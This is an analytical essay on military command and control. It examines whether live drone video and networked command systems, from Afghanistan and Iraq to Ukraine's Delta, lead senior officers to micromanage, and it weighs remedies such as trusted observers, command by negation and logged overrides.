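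Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, found that the captain did not understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or what they were likely to do. The vehicles were about 12 kilometers from his team. He blamed the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, along with command posts that had failed to give the captain evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

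Part of this was bias. Analysts watching the same video in Florida reported seeing children, but the crew doubted them and described the passengers to the captain mainly as men of military age. McHale found that the crew had ignored or played down anything suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force.

Part of the problem was poor communication. The analysts typed their observations to the crew, who then spoke to the captain by radio, so a correction could reach him only if the crew passed it on. Although the captain had the formal authority to decide, the people describing the video to him held much of the real authority. The higher headquarters might have prevented the strike by stepping in, which counts against the view that seniors should simply leave captains alone.

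Information overload became a prominent explanation nearly a year later, when Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel reported in The New York Times in January 2011 that military officials now saw it as an underlying cause. The crew had been watching video while handling dozens of typed messages and radio calls, and the workload may well have contributed. But overload would be a better explanation if the crew had missed the reports of children. They noticed those reports, argued about them and rejected them. On a quieter night, they might have had more time to reconsider, but they would still have wanted to believe that they had found an attack.

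### Too much data at the bottom

A company commander, like a headquarters, can have too much to look at. Major C. Wayne Culbreth, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that the U.S. Army's newest command network could overwhelm its captains. A brigade commander has a staff of about 150 to interpret the video, tracks and messages. A captain may receive much the same data on a single tablet in a basement under artillery fire. With her executive officer busy with supplies and her first sergeant moving the wounded, she has only a radio operator to help her.

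Culbreth imagines a system that cuts the delay between spotting a target and shooting at it from ten minutes to thirty seconds, but forces the captain to follow six chat streams and three video feeds. Her company might then fight more slowly even though it shoots faster. Culbreth wants the Army to measure the mental load on company commanders as strictly as network delay, and to filter what they receive according to the commander's intent, partly with AI.

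Culbreth argues from doctrine and an imagined scenario, supported by press reports from Ukraine. He measured nothing, and he develops AI decision tools for tactical commanders, so he has an interest in the remedy. But his argument fits the queue model, since a captain is also one person dealing with problems one at a time. It also complicates the network-centric promise that everyone would benefit from the same picture, because that picture can take up more of a captain's time than the call to headquarters it replaces.

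Some of the closest experimental evidence comes from *Conceptual Structure, Environmental Complexity and Task Performance* (1965), in which Streufert and Schroder had small teams play a simulated invasion while receiving between 2 and 25 messages every half hour. Teams were best at making decisions that fitted together into a plan when they received about 10 messages, or one every three minutes, and their planning got worse when they received more. Later experiments by Streufert and colleagues found that simple reactions to incoming messages kept increasing even as planning declined, so an overloaded headquarters could look very busy. The figure of 10 is specific to that game and its players, since a real message may take anywhere from two seconds to an hour to understand.

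More information can also do harm when there is plenty of time to read it. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave 32 people, some of them clinical psychologists, a man's case history in four installments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Guessing would have scored 20 percent. Their accuracy barely changed, from 26 percent to 28 percent, while their confidence rose from 33 percent to 53 percent.

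Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral Problems of Adhering to a Decision Policy*, found a similar pattern among eight experienced horse-race handicappers. With 40 facts about each horse instead of 5, they still picked the winner about 17 percent of the time, but their confidence rose from 19 percent to more than 30 percent. A general who has watched a compound for two hours may likewise be more confident than he was after ten minutes, but no more accurate.

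None of these experiments tested soldiers with a live feed, and the extra facts in the last two were apparently of little use, whereas video that shows mines on the far bank is useful. To test Culbreth's argument, researchers could give company commanders the same simulated mission with either one feed or six, then count their mistakes and time their decisions.

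## Live drone feeds and jammed networks in Ukraine

Commanders in Ukraine direct troops remotely under much harder conditions than American generals faced in Iraq and Afghanistan. Both armies watch their own troops by drone every day, but each constantly tries to jam the other's radios and destroy its headquarters. The Taliban and the Iraqi insurgents could do little to stop an American general from watching a battle and talking to the people in it.

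### What a command post can see

In July 2023, the journalist Patrikarakos (2023) described a Ukrainian brigade's bunker with three monitors, two of them split into four pictures each. They showed drone video from different points along 20 kilometers of trenches. The brigade commander stood in the middle of the room and barked voice messages into his phone, and then two of the screens went black.

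By 2026, Ukrainian units could share such video through Delta, the army's common operational picture, which runs on phones, tablets and computers. James Andreasen, a U.S. Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American command that assists Ukraine, describes the system in an article for the Modern War Institute. Each symbol on the map can include a picture, time, location and the name or handle of whoever reported it, so a crew about to strike a vehicle can ask the crew that found it whether it is still moving.

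Vezha, the part of Delta that handles live video, lets users choose which drones to watch. Andreasen describes an operator with 30 feeds on one dashboard, selected from a larger pool. Software called Avengers scans the connected video for military equipment, and a person checks each detection before adding it to the map. Ukraine's Ministry of Defense says Avengers identifies 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in the video and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect an item. The 70 percent figure excludes equipment hidden from the camera and doesn't measure how many detections are false.

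In September 2024, Ukrainian officials said Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, David Kirichenko reported for CEPA, an American think tank. That is up to about 70 an hour across the whole front. Some are presumably repeat sightings, and many need no decision, but a general who insisted on approving every strike would still quickly fall behind.

Several levels of command can watch the same events. A brigade staff, a battalion commander, a drone crew and a neighboring unit each see the parts of Delta that their permissions allow. A neighbor's video can provide useful information. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) describes a visit to a drone regiment's command post, where a neighboring unit's feed showed a Russian tank's gun glowing white, meaning it had fired recently.

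In Mission Control, a newer service in Delta, drone crews enter their drone, launch type, route and task, and commanders can follow all the crews in real time without paper reports, according to NextGenDefense. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, promised faster decisions "without manual mode and intuition". "Manual mode" is a Ukrainian expression for running everything personally from the top. Mission Control could make that unnecessary, but it would also help a general who wanted to run every crew personally.

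Commanders can use the same records to review a day's work. A drone battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade logs every flight and all the ammunition it uses. In the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade* (2026), the battalion's chief of staff describes going over the results at the end of the day. Russia has gone further in tracking individuals. Since 2025 its military has collected drone video along with each pilot's results, linked to a personal identifier, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

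The enemy may also be watching a drone's live feed. Watling (2025) reports in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Ukrainian units intercept video from Russian drones to learn what the Russians are targeting. Jack Watling studies land warfare at RUSI, a London defense think tank, and based the paper on visits to Ukrainian units and their headquarters.

### Whether decisions have moved up

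The clearest field evidence of remotely directed soldiers concerns the Russian army. In the summer of 2025, Watling reviewed footage of Russian soldiers infiltrating Ukrainian lines in groups of two to five. They held thermal sheeting away from their bodies to mask their heat. Each had a radio hung around his neck and a flashlight between his legs so he could see his feet. A command post followed them by drone and guided them to their hiding place.

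Watling does not say what level these command posts were. If a company or battalion officer was on the radio, the decision moved from the soldiers to a fairly junior officer, much less far up than when a four-star general chooses a bomb.

Drones did not create the Russian habit of close control. RUSI's *The Russians' kill-chain is improving* quotes a 2022 study which found that Russian leaders were culturally averse to giving subordinates the context they needed to exercise judgment. Jan Kallberg, in an opinion piece written for CEPA about 18 months into the war, cites intercepted conversations in which Russian commanders directed, threatened and cursed their subordinates. An army that already worked this way would naturally use drones to control subordinates even more closely.

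Ukrainian complaints focus on the former commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. According to ČT24's *Drapatyj do ukrajinské armády „přinesl svobodu“ a vypracoval válečný plán*, a Czech summary of reporting by Ukrainska Pravda, a senior military source said that Syrskyi gave some brigade commanders the exact coordinates of the positions they were to take up. He also heard reports from all his commanders every day. He could have done all of this with a map and a telephone, so the complaint is good evidence that he centralized command, but not that he used video to do it.

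Staff sergeant Vitalii Tomchyshak complains that senior officers too often overrule combat commanders without understanding the situation. Arab News' *Ukraine's army seeks to give frontline commanders more authority* links such complaints to Soviet attitudes that persist among some senior officers. Those attitudes are older than the drones, so they are a serious alternative to drone feeds as an explanation for why senior officers intervene.

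Syrskyi's successor, Mykhailo Drapatyi, took over in July 2026 and stopped directing brigades himself. ČT24 reports that he wants commanders to give him statistics, analysis of problems and possible solutions instead of a standard account of events. He has also been cutting meetings and paperwork, according to NV's *Drapatyi cuts unnecessary meetings, paperwork and reporting requirements* (2026). Ukraine kept Delta and its drones under the new general, so much the same technology allowed both tighter and looser control, as it had under Franks between 2001 and 2003.

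It is less clear how far the change has reached. In *Ukraine's military leadership shake-up* (Mukhina, 2026), Yurii Butusov, who commands a drone company near Kharkiv, credits Drapatyi with loosening one-man command. But in *Greatest threat to front is incompetent decisions and lies within higher command*, he says that troops in his own sector have noticed no change. Both statements can be true, because he also praises particular decisions elsewhere on the front. But they come from one officer and shouldn't count as independent reports.

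Other accounts suggest that delegation has worked. Bondar (2025), in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, writes that Ukrainian leaders gave small units and junior officers wide autonomy early in the war. Central orders alone could not contain rapid Russian advances along a front of more than 1,000 kilometers. Many units had only improvised video at the time, so this success doesn't show what the same leaders would have done with 30 feeds.

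Digi24's *Bilanțul armatei ucrainene după primele două luni cu un nou comandant*, which summarizes a Kyiv Post assessment, credits Drapatyi's delegation of authority with canceling out Russia's advantage in numbers in some sectors. Its main example is the Third Corps, which retook about 176 square kilometers near Lyman. But that fighting began before Drapatyi took command, since it had lasted about three months and he had been in command for only ten weeks. The corps is also one of the most skilled and best supplied in the army. Delegation may have helped, but the corps would probably have done better than most under any commander.

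Andreasen provides the best evidence of delegation alongside live video. He reports that Ukrainian forces give much of the authority to attack a target to the lowest level able to act, while higher headquarters can still watch and redirect the effort. He wants the U.S. Army to adopt Delta, so he has a reason to present it favorably. His account also concerns strikes on targets, whereas the complaint about Syrskyi concerns where brigades should take up positions. An army could easily delegate strikes and centralize decisions about ground, particularly if losing a village embarrasses generals more than missing a target.

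There is little direct evidence that Ukrainian brigade commanders steer squads by video. The commander in the 2023 bunker could see the trenches and send messages, but that doesn't make him a tactical general. Roger McDermott, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, warns that live drone video tempts brigade commanders to micromanage. He notes that a blue icon can't show whether a company's leader has slept in 48 hours. But the case he describes in detail, which illustrates the danger of stale orders, is from August 1915, when a Russian regiment that had begun withdrawing hours earlier received an order to stay forward.

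*Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield* (Watling, 2023) gives a more modern illustration, though it is also not from Ukraine. A division commander notices an area that nobody is watching. Under the old system, he would tell his staff or a subordinate commander, who would weigh the need to watch it against other tasks. On a fully connected network, he can pick a reconnaissance unit from the map and send it there himself. The unit's commander may not know that it has moved, or why.

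Authority might also concentrate at the middle levels of command. Watling recommends pushing more of it down to brigades, according to Defense One (2025), which would be delegation in a NATO army. But a brigade headquarters watching live video of a sergeant's trench is still several levels above him. Decisions about Iraqi targets similarly converged on the air operations center in 2003. Researchers would need records of who gave each order, and from which command post, to find out whether this has happened in Ukraine.

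### Transmitting under fire

Central direction has another drawback when the enemy can detect and jam transmissions. General Mark Milley, then the U.S. Army's chief of staff, made this argument in 2017. According to Breaking Defense, he said the Army micromanaged its subordinates "all the time" and would lose battles and wars if it fought that way.

Milley thought American officers had grown used to fighting lightly armed enemies. He expected a more capable state to destroy headquarters that stayed in one place and to use jamming to degrade communications or cut them off. Units out of contact with their superiors would still have to fight, even if their leaders were used to asking permission.

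Milley's remedy was "disciplined disobedience". An officer ordered to destroy the enemy on Hill 101 who finds them on Hill 102 should take Hill 102 without calling back for permission. He weakened this advice by saying of subordinates who fail to achieve the commander's intent, "If they fail, you fire them," because a captain who heard that might well decide to call first.

The war has confirmed that headquarters are vulnerable. Bondar reports successful strikes on both sides' command posts, some after Russian forces intercepted Ukrainian signals. Ukrainian commanders responded by moving often, spreading out their staffs and restricting communications.

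Kallberg makes the stronger claim that micromanagement itself had become "punishable by death". He cites a social media account that listed 603 Russian officers, from major to general, as confirmed dead. He says most of them died when Ukraine found and destroyed their command posts, but he gives no breakdown by cause. He also describes how wireless networks, heat and noisy generators expose NATO command posts. A general who sent only a statement of intent would probably be harder to find because he would communicate less, but he would still need electricity, and his generators could give him away. Kallberg's figures can't show how many of the dead officers would have survived by delegating more.

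Live video puts the drone's crew at risk as well as the general. The crew of a surveillance drone has to transmit from near the front, with up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment that it can't move quickly. Watling reports that Russian forces systematically hunt both drone pilots and command posts. If commanders at headquarters ask for another hour of video out of curiosity, the crew bears much of the danger.

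Interference between friendly systems is also a major problem for controlling large operations, according to *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024), a study written with the Ukrainian General Staff. By August 2025, units often had to coordinate their jammers and radios down to platoon level.

The more successful Ukrainian assault units that Watling observed jam heavily before and during an attack to keep enemy drones away, which also interferes with their own drones. They also prefer to attack in bad weather and at the times of day when thermal cameras work least well. A brigade commander may therefore see the preparations very well but the assault poorly. If soldiers have learned to rely on the commander's help, they lose it just as they reach the enemy trench.

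Milley's prediction about units that have learned to wait is harder to check. Jamming and strikes on headquarters are well documented, but these studies do not compare how units with different habits behaved after losing contact. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* describes Ukrainian infantry spending six months at the front under constant threat from drones. That shows how long small groups may have to hold out, but soldiers may still have a working radio even when vehicles can't reach them.

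### What better links change

Communications have also held up better than Milley's argument might suggest. Bondar writes that the Starlink satellite network withstood intensive jamming, partly because its owner, SpaceX, updated the software quickly. American-made radios that hop between frequencies also kept working. The Australian Army Research Centre describes jamming in the war as continuous but says some frequencies are always available.

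This weakens the argument that armies must delegate because they will lose all contact, but it doesn't guarantee a link good enough for steering a squad. By May 2026, ChinaTalk was describing Russia's attempts to jam Starlink as increasingly serious. An unreliable link may even be worse than none for a unit that is used to asking for orders, because a captain who expects the radio back in ten minutes may put off a decision that one who knows it is dead would have to make.

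Fiber-optic drones send their video and controls along a thin cable that unwinds as they fly, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. They have become more valuable as ordinary radio links have become less reliable. Babel's *Бойові командири сперечаються, чому просідає фронт* reports that Russian jammers now cover 1.3 and 5.8 gigahertz, the two frequencies on which most Ukrainian attack drones send video. As a result, those drones no longer reach the Russian rear.

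But the cable protects only the connection between the drone and its pilot. A distant headquarters needs another link to receive the video, and another to speak to the infantry. Watling points out that the enemy can also find and attack the pilot. Fiber therefore helps a drone crew near the front more than it helps a general who wants to direct a squad.

Kirichenko quotes Lyuba Shipovich, the head of a Ukrainian technology group, as saying that Delta can also work offline. A captain who lost her connection could keep the map, though it would gradually become outdated. It would be most useful to her if she already had the authority to act on it.

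In a 2023 paper, Watling challenges the advice to keep quiet. He argues that sensors are now so good that forces can hide only temporarily, and that a silent force loses track of what is happening around it. He would have forces transmit constantly but make their signals hard to interpret. For orders from higher headquarters, he proposes a shared data store that commanders can reach by satellite whenever it is safe, so the sender and receiver need not be connected at the same time. This would work well for sending a plan and a statement of intent, but would be useless for telling individual soldiers exactly where to stand.

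### Directing inexperienced troops

The argument for remote direction is stronger when the soldiers are inexperienced. A new squad leader may not recognize a mined path or realize he is walking into another unit's field of fire. An experienced officer watching a drone feed could warn him in seconds, which would help him more than being told to use his initiative.

A commander's intent is of little use to soldiers who lack the training to understand it, and both armies have had many such soldiers. Ukraine led its 2023 offensive mostly with new brigades while experienced troops held the existing line. Watling and colleagues attribute many of the new brigades' tactical mistakes to a lack of training time. In January 2026, RUSI's *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* quoted Watling's view that Russian forces struggled with complicated maneuvers because soldiers lacked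 the training to understand their orders.

The Russian infiltrators show that remote direction can make barely trained men militarily useful. Watling describes a casual disregard for these soldiers' lives, so their example isn't evidence that remote direction saves lives. He also finds that poor training and heavy losses stop Russian units from gaining experience. Such an army may need to direct each new group as closely as the last.

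The officers watching on screens may be learning too, and may outrank the soldier in the trench without knowing any more about the problem. In December 2026, Ukraine's General Staff acknowledged that many officers had learned to command only during the war (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's army admits many officers learned to command only at war*). It began a review in which subordinates rate their commanders anonymously. Commanders who fall short get a development plan and a course, and may have to change jobs if they don't improve.

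An officer with a drone feed can start directing untrained soldiers right away, while training people at the front to make their own decisions takes longer. Arab News reports that in 2026 Ukraine pulled 103 squad commanders out of the line for a three-month course in making decisions independently, and 88 graduated. The commanders' units had to manage without them during the course.

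## Which decisions belong at the top, and how to share a picture without moving the rest

Control from above is easiest to justify for inexperienced troops, but experienced commanders may sometimes need close direction too. *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (Lamb, 2020), a paper from the U.S. National Defense University, makes the fullest argument that they do. Christopher Lamb reviewed how American civilian leaders have overseen military operations since World War II and concluded that too little oversight did far more harm than too much. He thinks people blame some failures on meddling when senior leaders were in fact not watching closely enough. His examples include the American intervention in Somalia and the Iran-Contra scandal, in which White House staff secretly arranged arms sales to Iran.

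Lamb also argues that because a leader answers for the whole operation, she has to notice when one part of it is about to ruin the rest, and that stopping this will sometimes mean getting involved in the details. He gives examples of leaders who strongly condemned micromanagement and practiced it anyway.

Lamb argues that leaders should override a subordinate only when the mission is at risk and their "broader field of vision" lets them see something that people lower down can't. A leader who intervenes because of what worked for him as a young officer is second-guessing. The brigadier general who placed individual soldiers in Iraq would probably fail this test, since he could learn little from Baghdad about where a soldier should stand. According to the publisher's description of the paper, Lamb says senior officers do more unproductive micromanaging than presidents and defense secretaries.

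Lamb's history is mostly about civilians supervising generals. A president knows things about the purpose of a war that no general does, while a colonel's advantage over a captain is usually smaller. Hindsight may also bias the history, because after any failure a historian can nearly always find something that a senior leader could have stopped.

### Good tactics that stayed local

Lamb's main example from inside the military is that senior officers were reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigades in Iraq. He says an Army study of the brigades found that good tactics failed to spread as a result. If every colonel may choose his own method, a colonel who chooses a bad one can keep using it for a year.

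The city of Tal Afar is a well-known local success. Colonel H. R. McMaster's cavalry regiment fought insurgents there in 2005 using ten principles he had worked out beforehand. They included strengthening the rule of law and controlling his own troops' behavior and firepower, according to FPRI (2017), an American foreign policy institute. A change at the top in 2007 was needed to move the whole force toward protecting civilians. *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, the Army's official history by Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues, describes how troops spread from large bases into Baghdad's neighborhoods and violence fell.

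This supports Lamb, though five extra brigades arrived at the same time, so the new method can't be credited with the whole result. The years before 2007, when senior officers were spreading the wrong method, are harder for him to explain. Army Times' *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019) reports the history's finding that commanders who found new solutions were often ignored and even penalized. It also attributes the concentration of troops on large bases to General George Casey, then the commander in Iraq.

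Another major change, the Sunni Awakening, began locally when former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. Senior leaders took a considerable risk by backing it. According to a book extract in Force India's *How the evolving counter insurgency doctrine played out during operations in Iraq*, General Raymond Odierno spent much of his time setting boundaries for his brigade commanders, then trusted them to judge which former enemies were sincere.

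In Iraq, then, senior leaders were most useful when they noticed what was working in one place and got other units to adopt it. That requires comparing brigades over months, and a live feed adds little to that comparison.

### Aircraft in penny packets

The argument for central control is older and stronger in air warfare. Early in the North African campaign of World War II, the Allies divided their aircraft among several organizations with separate chains of command. Hinote (2009), in *Centralized Control and Decentralized Execution*, writes that this weakened them against the German air force and led to the deaths of many soldiers. Arthur Tedder, a senior Allied air commander, complained that airpower in "penny packets" was worse than useless. In July 1943 the U.S. Army wrote central control of aircraft into its doctrine, in capital letters.

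If five divisions each own 12 aircraft, a division that comes under attack has 12 to defend it, while the other 48 may have little to do. A single air commander could send all 60, because aircraft can get from one division to another in minutes. Infantry can't, so the case for a single commander is much weaker for infantry.

Central control has drawbacks even in air operations. Clint Hinote, an Air Force officer who had planned air operations over Iraq and Afghanistan, notes that in World War I an artillery battery and its airborne observers worked better once they knew each other. In the Korean War, the U.S. Marines kept their own aircraft nearby. Gerber (1999), in *Adaptive Command and Control of Theater Airpower*, says that this gave Marines on the ground more effective support, but that the Air Force thought it wasted aircraft needed elsewhere. Both services could have been right, since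 the Marines were judging their own battle while the Air Force was considering the whole theater.

Hinote treats the choice of which decisions belong at the top as a trade-off, and he thinks the slogan in his paper's title is turning into dogma. A version of Air Force doctrine written after President Johnson's involvement in bombing North Vietnam was more useful, because it called for commanders to allocate aircraft centrally but leave control of specific missions to lower levels. For example, one commander should decide which division gets the 60 aircraft available this afternoon, but he needn't tell the pilots how to attack.

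Hinote also uses a case from the American Civil War to show how delegation can go wrong. In 1863 General Robert E. Lee gave his cavalry commander, J. E. B. Stuart, broad discretion over where to cross the Potomac River. Stuart lost contact with Lee, who began the Battle of Gettysburg without much of the cavalry he relied on to find the enemy.

### When a decision should move up

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, complain that mission command starts with a bias toward delegation but gives officers no tools for working out where control should lie. A rough test is to compare what a superior's judgment adds with what it costs to wait for it. A decision should move up if:

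(S − C) × L > W × T

S is the chance that the superior chooses correctly, and C is the chance that the captain does. L is the loss from a wrong choice, W is the loss from each hour of delay, and T is the number of extra hours the superior takes.

Suppose the captain at the river would choose correctly 70 percent of the time and her colonel 80 percent. A mistake does 100 units of harm, and each hour of delay does 4. Asking the colonel then prevents an average of 10 units of harm from mistakes, so it is worth waiting up to two and a half hours for an answer. In the earlier queue, the average wait for an answer was one hour when 5 problems arrived per hour and more than three hours when 5.7 did, so the captain should ask on the quieter night but not on the busier one.

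Her question also delays everyone else in the queue. If an hour's delay harms them as much as it harms her, one more question when the colonel is getting five an hour adds six hours of delay in total, a loss of 24 units for a gain of 10. When he is getting three an hour, it adds only 40 minutes, a loss of less than 3 units. If she counts everyone's delay, she should ask only when the colonel has plenty of time to spare.

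High stakes alone don't justify moving a decision up, because they increase the value of better knowledge no matter who has it. Suppose a mistake does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100. If the colonel would be right 80 percent of the time and his subordinate 70 percent, moving the decision to the colonel prevents 100 units of harm on average. But if the colonel would be right only 60 percent of the time, moving it adds 100 units on average.

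A superior is most likely to know more than his subordinates when a decision has political consequences, because he has a better idea of what the government wants and what would embarrass it. If those consequences are irreversible, a wrong decision also does more harm, because nobody can repair it later. He has a similar advantage when several units want the same scarce asset, since none of them can see how badly the others need it, and when one unit's choice changes what another should do. In each case, the decision belongs at the top only if there is enough time and the superior can understand the facts that reach him.

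Britain faced a decision in May 1940 that meets all these conditions. German tanks had broken through in France, and the French wanted more British fighters. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, warned that draining the home defenses could lose Britain as well as France. Fighters were scarce, a squadron lost in France could not defend London, and the government had days to decide. A squadron leader in France could hardly have judged this. The conditions help identify who should decide, but they don't guarantee that the decision will be good. The War Cabinet sent more fighters at first and only later refused.

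By this test, control of the rescue on Takur Ghar should have stayed with the officer near the mountain. Minutes mattered, and the staff in Oman knew less about the area than that officer and had a worse radio link. The staff had a video feed, and the rescue involved scarce helicopters and gunships from several organizations, but these were not enough to justify moving control to Oman.

Whether a senior commander should take over a decision can depend on whether he is at the scene. Erwin Rommel, whom many admirers of mission command treat as a model, took over from his regimental commanders at moments of crisis in France in 1940, according to Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider*. But Rommel was at the front and could see much of what the colonels saw, while a general watching a drone feed has the same authority but sees only part of the scene.

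### Trusted observers

A commander who delegates most decisions still needs to know how things are going. One way to find out is van Creveld's "directed telescope". In *The Directed Telescope*, a U.S. Army staff college study, Griffin (1985) uses the term for trusted junior officers whom a commander sends to look at part of his army or the enemy's. Napoleon sent one aide to report on a corps' infantry, guns, supplies and hospitals, and on any rumors he heard there.

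In World War II, the British Army built a more formal system called Phantom. Its officers worked with front-line divisions and radioed what they learned to higher headquarters, often within half an hour of an event. They had to report facts rather than their own conclusions, and every message had to name its source. The American Third Army had a similar service, whose officers could send a message only after the division's operations staff had approved it.

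Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery preferred to send six to eight young combat veterans, mostly majors, to different parts of the front each day and question them closely when they returned. He wanted to know things like where the forward patrols really were, how much ammunition was left and what the local commander planned to do the next day.

At the river, a major from division could ride with the captain. The major could see how fast the water was moving, inspect the farm bridge and tell division why the column had stopped, so the captain wouldn't have to write a report. Division would find it much harder to position a squad from the major's account than from live video, which helps protect the captain's authority.

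Observers of this kind have to be good officers, so battalions lose officers they would otherwise have. A high proportion of Montgomery's observers were killed in action. Armies disbanded these units soon after the war because peacetime budgets could not cover their officers and radios.

The arrangement fails when observers acquire power over the people they observe. Field Marshal Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French armies early in World War I, removed many commanders after adverse reports from his liaison officers. A captain who expects to be removed after a bad report will show the observer as little as possible. Some American officers in World War II thought the liaison officers sent to them were spies, and General Eisenhower warned that careless use of such a service could damage relations between commanders. Griffin says divisions later asked for the observers because they brought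 useful news as well as sending it.

Griffin considers abuses the exception, but he drew his cases from material available at the staff college, and most of them feature famous commanders. The Army office that requested the study also asked how units with such observers performed relative to units without them. Griffin offers examples but no systematic comparison, so it is hard to know how much Montgomery's majors contributed to his victories.

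Lee had seen the need for something similar. In March 1863, about three months before Stuart's ride, he asked the Confederate president for a corps of officers to make sure commanders obeyed orders. An officer riding with Stuart might have reminded him how badly Lee needed the cavalry, but would have had trouble getting a message back past the Union army.

### Acting unless told to stop

The U.S. Navy's command by negation lets a superior review a decision without delaying it. The admiral in charge of a group of ships gives subordinates authority over particular jobs, such as air defense or hunting submarines. They act on their own judgment and tell him what they are doing or intend to do. He speaks only to stop or change an action, and his silence counts as consent. He keeps stop authority, the right to halt an operation without first asking permission. AI developers also have to assign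 this authority to someone.

The captain at the river would announce that she was heading for the farm bridge and keep moving unless someone objected. This reduces the load on her superior. The leader in the queue example could settle six problems an hour. If he instead spends one minute reading each announcement and another ten looking into one in every 20, he averages a minute and a half per announcement and can handle 40 an hour. If more than 40 arrive, he will miss some that he should have stopped, but nobody will be waiting for him.

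Subordinates have to keep announcing what they are doing, which takes time and may reveal their position to an enemy. The superior has to follow events closely enough to object in time. His silence may mean that he agrees, that he is busy or that his radio is broken, so irreversible decisions may need a spoken answer. If he objects too often, his subordinates will learn to wait for him, and the arrangement will turn back into asking permission.

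A superior's chance to object is also of little use if he knows only what the subordinate has told him. On July 3, 1988, the captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* told his superior in the Persian Gulf that an Iranian fighter was approaching and that he intended to fire if it came within 20 miles. The superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The aircraft was an airliner, and all 290 people aboard died when the cruiser shot it down. The captain had asked for agreement instead of relying on silence, so this was not a pure case of command by negation. But his superior could have stopped him, and had no independent way to discover the crew's mistake in the few minutes available.

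### Eyes on, hands off

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American counterterrorism forces in Iraq from 2003, called his approach "eyes on, hands off". He describes it in *Team of Teams* (2015). Almost every day he held a video conference open to people throughout his command and in partner agencies, who heard what other units had learned and how he thought about it. He also let people who had previously needed his approval for raids and strikes make those decisions themselves. When his staff used to wake him to approve a strike, he rarely knew anything important that they didn't.

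McChrystal says his forces went from 18 raids in August 2004 to about 300 a month two years later. The conference grew to as many as 7,000 people for up to two hours, or up to 14,000 hours of staff time in a day. He thought the shared knowledge was worth the time.

The number of raids measures activity, and an increase could include more raids on the wrong houses. McChrystal's command also gained surveillance aircraft and analysts during those years, so delegation was only one of the changes. His troops were among the most carefully selected in the world, and the main account of the method's success is his own. The method may have worked very well, but an ordinary brigade with new lieutenants couldn't count on the same result.

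This approach depends heavily on the general's restraint. Nothing prevents his successor from using the same screens to run each raid. Even when a general is restrained, a critical question he asks in front of thousands of people may sound like an order.

### Who may call, and why

A firmer arrangement is to let only one headquarters speak to a unit in action. Everyone else can watch, but must send questions to a duty officer at that headquarters, who answers as many as possible without disturbing the unit. On Takur Ghar, this rule would have kept the survivors' only satellite radio free for them to report on the fight.

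In 1976, days after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the Korean demilitarized zone, American and South Korean troops went into the zone to cut down a tree. The American ambassador tried to pull the telephone away from General Richard Stilwell so that he could speak to the task force commander himself. According to Stilwell's chief of staff, the general held on and offered to relay any questions the president had.

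Feeding information upward can reduce the number of calls from superiors. According to Lamb, Admiral Joseph Metcalf kept Washington informed during the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 to preserve his freedom to decide. This takes effort from the commander's staff, but it fits Lamb's advice that officers shouldn't assume a request for information is an attempt at control.

A rule about callers can also block important information. The Rangers flew to the wrong place on Takur Ghar after an instruction went through several relays, and analysts in Florida could not tell the captain in Uruzgan directly about the children they had seen. The rule needs an exception for warnings. Anyone who sees a danger that the unit probably can't see should be able to break in and describe it, but not give orders. A major running the radio channel will find it hard to refuse a four-star general, so a commander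 senior enough to refuse has to enforce the rule.

A rule could also require the general to record his reason whenever he overrides a subordinate. Based on Lamb's test, he would state what he knew that the subordinate didn't and why the mission was at risk. He would have to write or dictate this before anyone knew the outcome of the operation, because people can usually give a better explanation in hindsight.

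Such records would help researchers, who have never had a good count of how often generals intervene. They could also help a general build the reputation for restraint that economists think would encourage subordinates, because captains could see how rarely he overruled anyone. Each entry would take a minute or two during an operation, and someone would have to check the records later. If the log fails, it will probably be because officers learn to write "risk to force" every time. A log could even encourage interference if it proves that a general was watching and did nothing, so a deliberate choice to leave a captain alone should be an equally respectable entry.

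### Practice with the network off

Armies can test whether subordinates still know how to act alone by cutting the link during an exercise. The captain acts on her orders and the commander's intent, and her colonel practices waiting, since he only finds out afterward what she did. If her choice surprises him, he may have written a poor statement of intent, or she may have misunderstood a good one.

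The economic model of a firm gives another reason to hold exercises without the network. In the model, a fast link overloaded the leader only when the organization cut training in response to it. The exercises maintain those skills even after they seem unnecessary. David Gerber adds that an air force built for decentralized control can centralize when it wants to, but one built for centralized control has a harder time decentralizing. He proposed this from theory and hadn't tested it in combat, but it is plausible, because a headquarters can take back a decision in seconds, while a captain may need years to learn how to make it.

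These exercises use up scarce training time, and units will probably perform worse in them, at least at first. They teach little if units know that the network will return at noon, because they can wait until then. Organizers may also dislike the results. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, the retired Marine general playing the enemy used motorcycle messengers to avoid electronic surveillance and sank much of the American fleet. The organizers refloated the ships and continued with tighter rules.

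### Tight information and loose decisions

*Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), a July paper for the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, argues that commanders should couple information tightly and decisions loosely. Everyone should share an understanding of the situation and the aim, but subordinates should not need permission for most of what they do. Major Greg Galey, an Air Force officer who teaches command and control, thinks headquarters often assume they must make the decisions in a fight because they can observe it.

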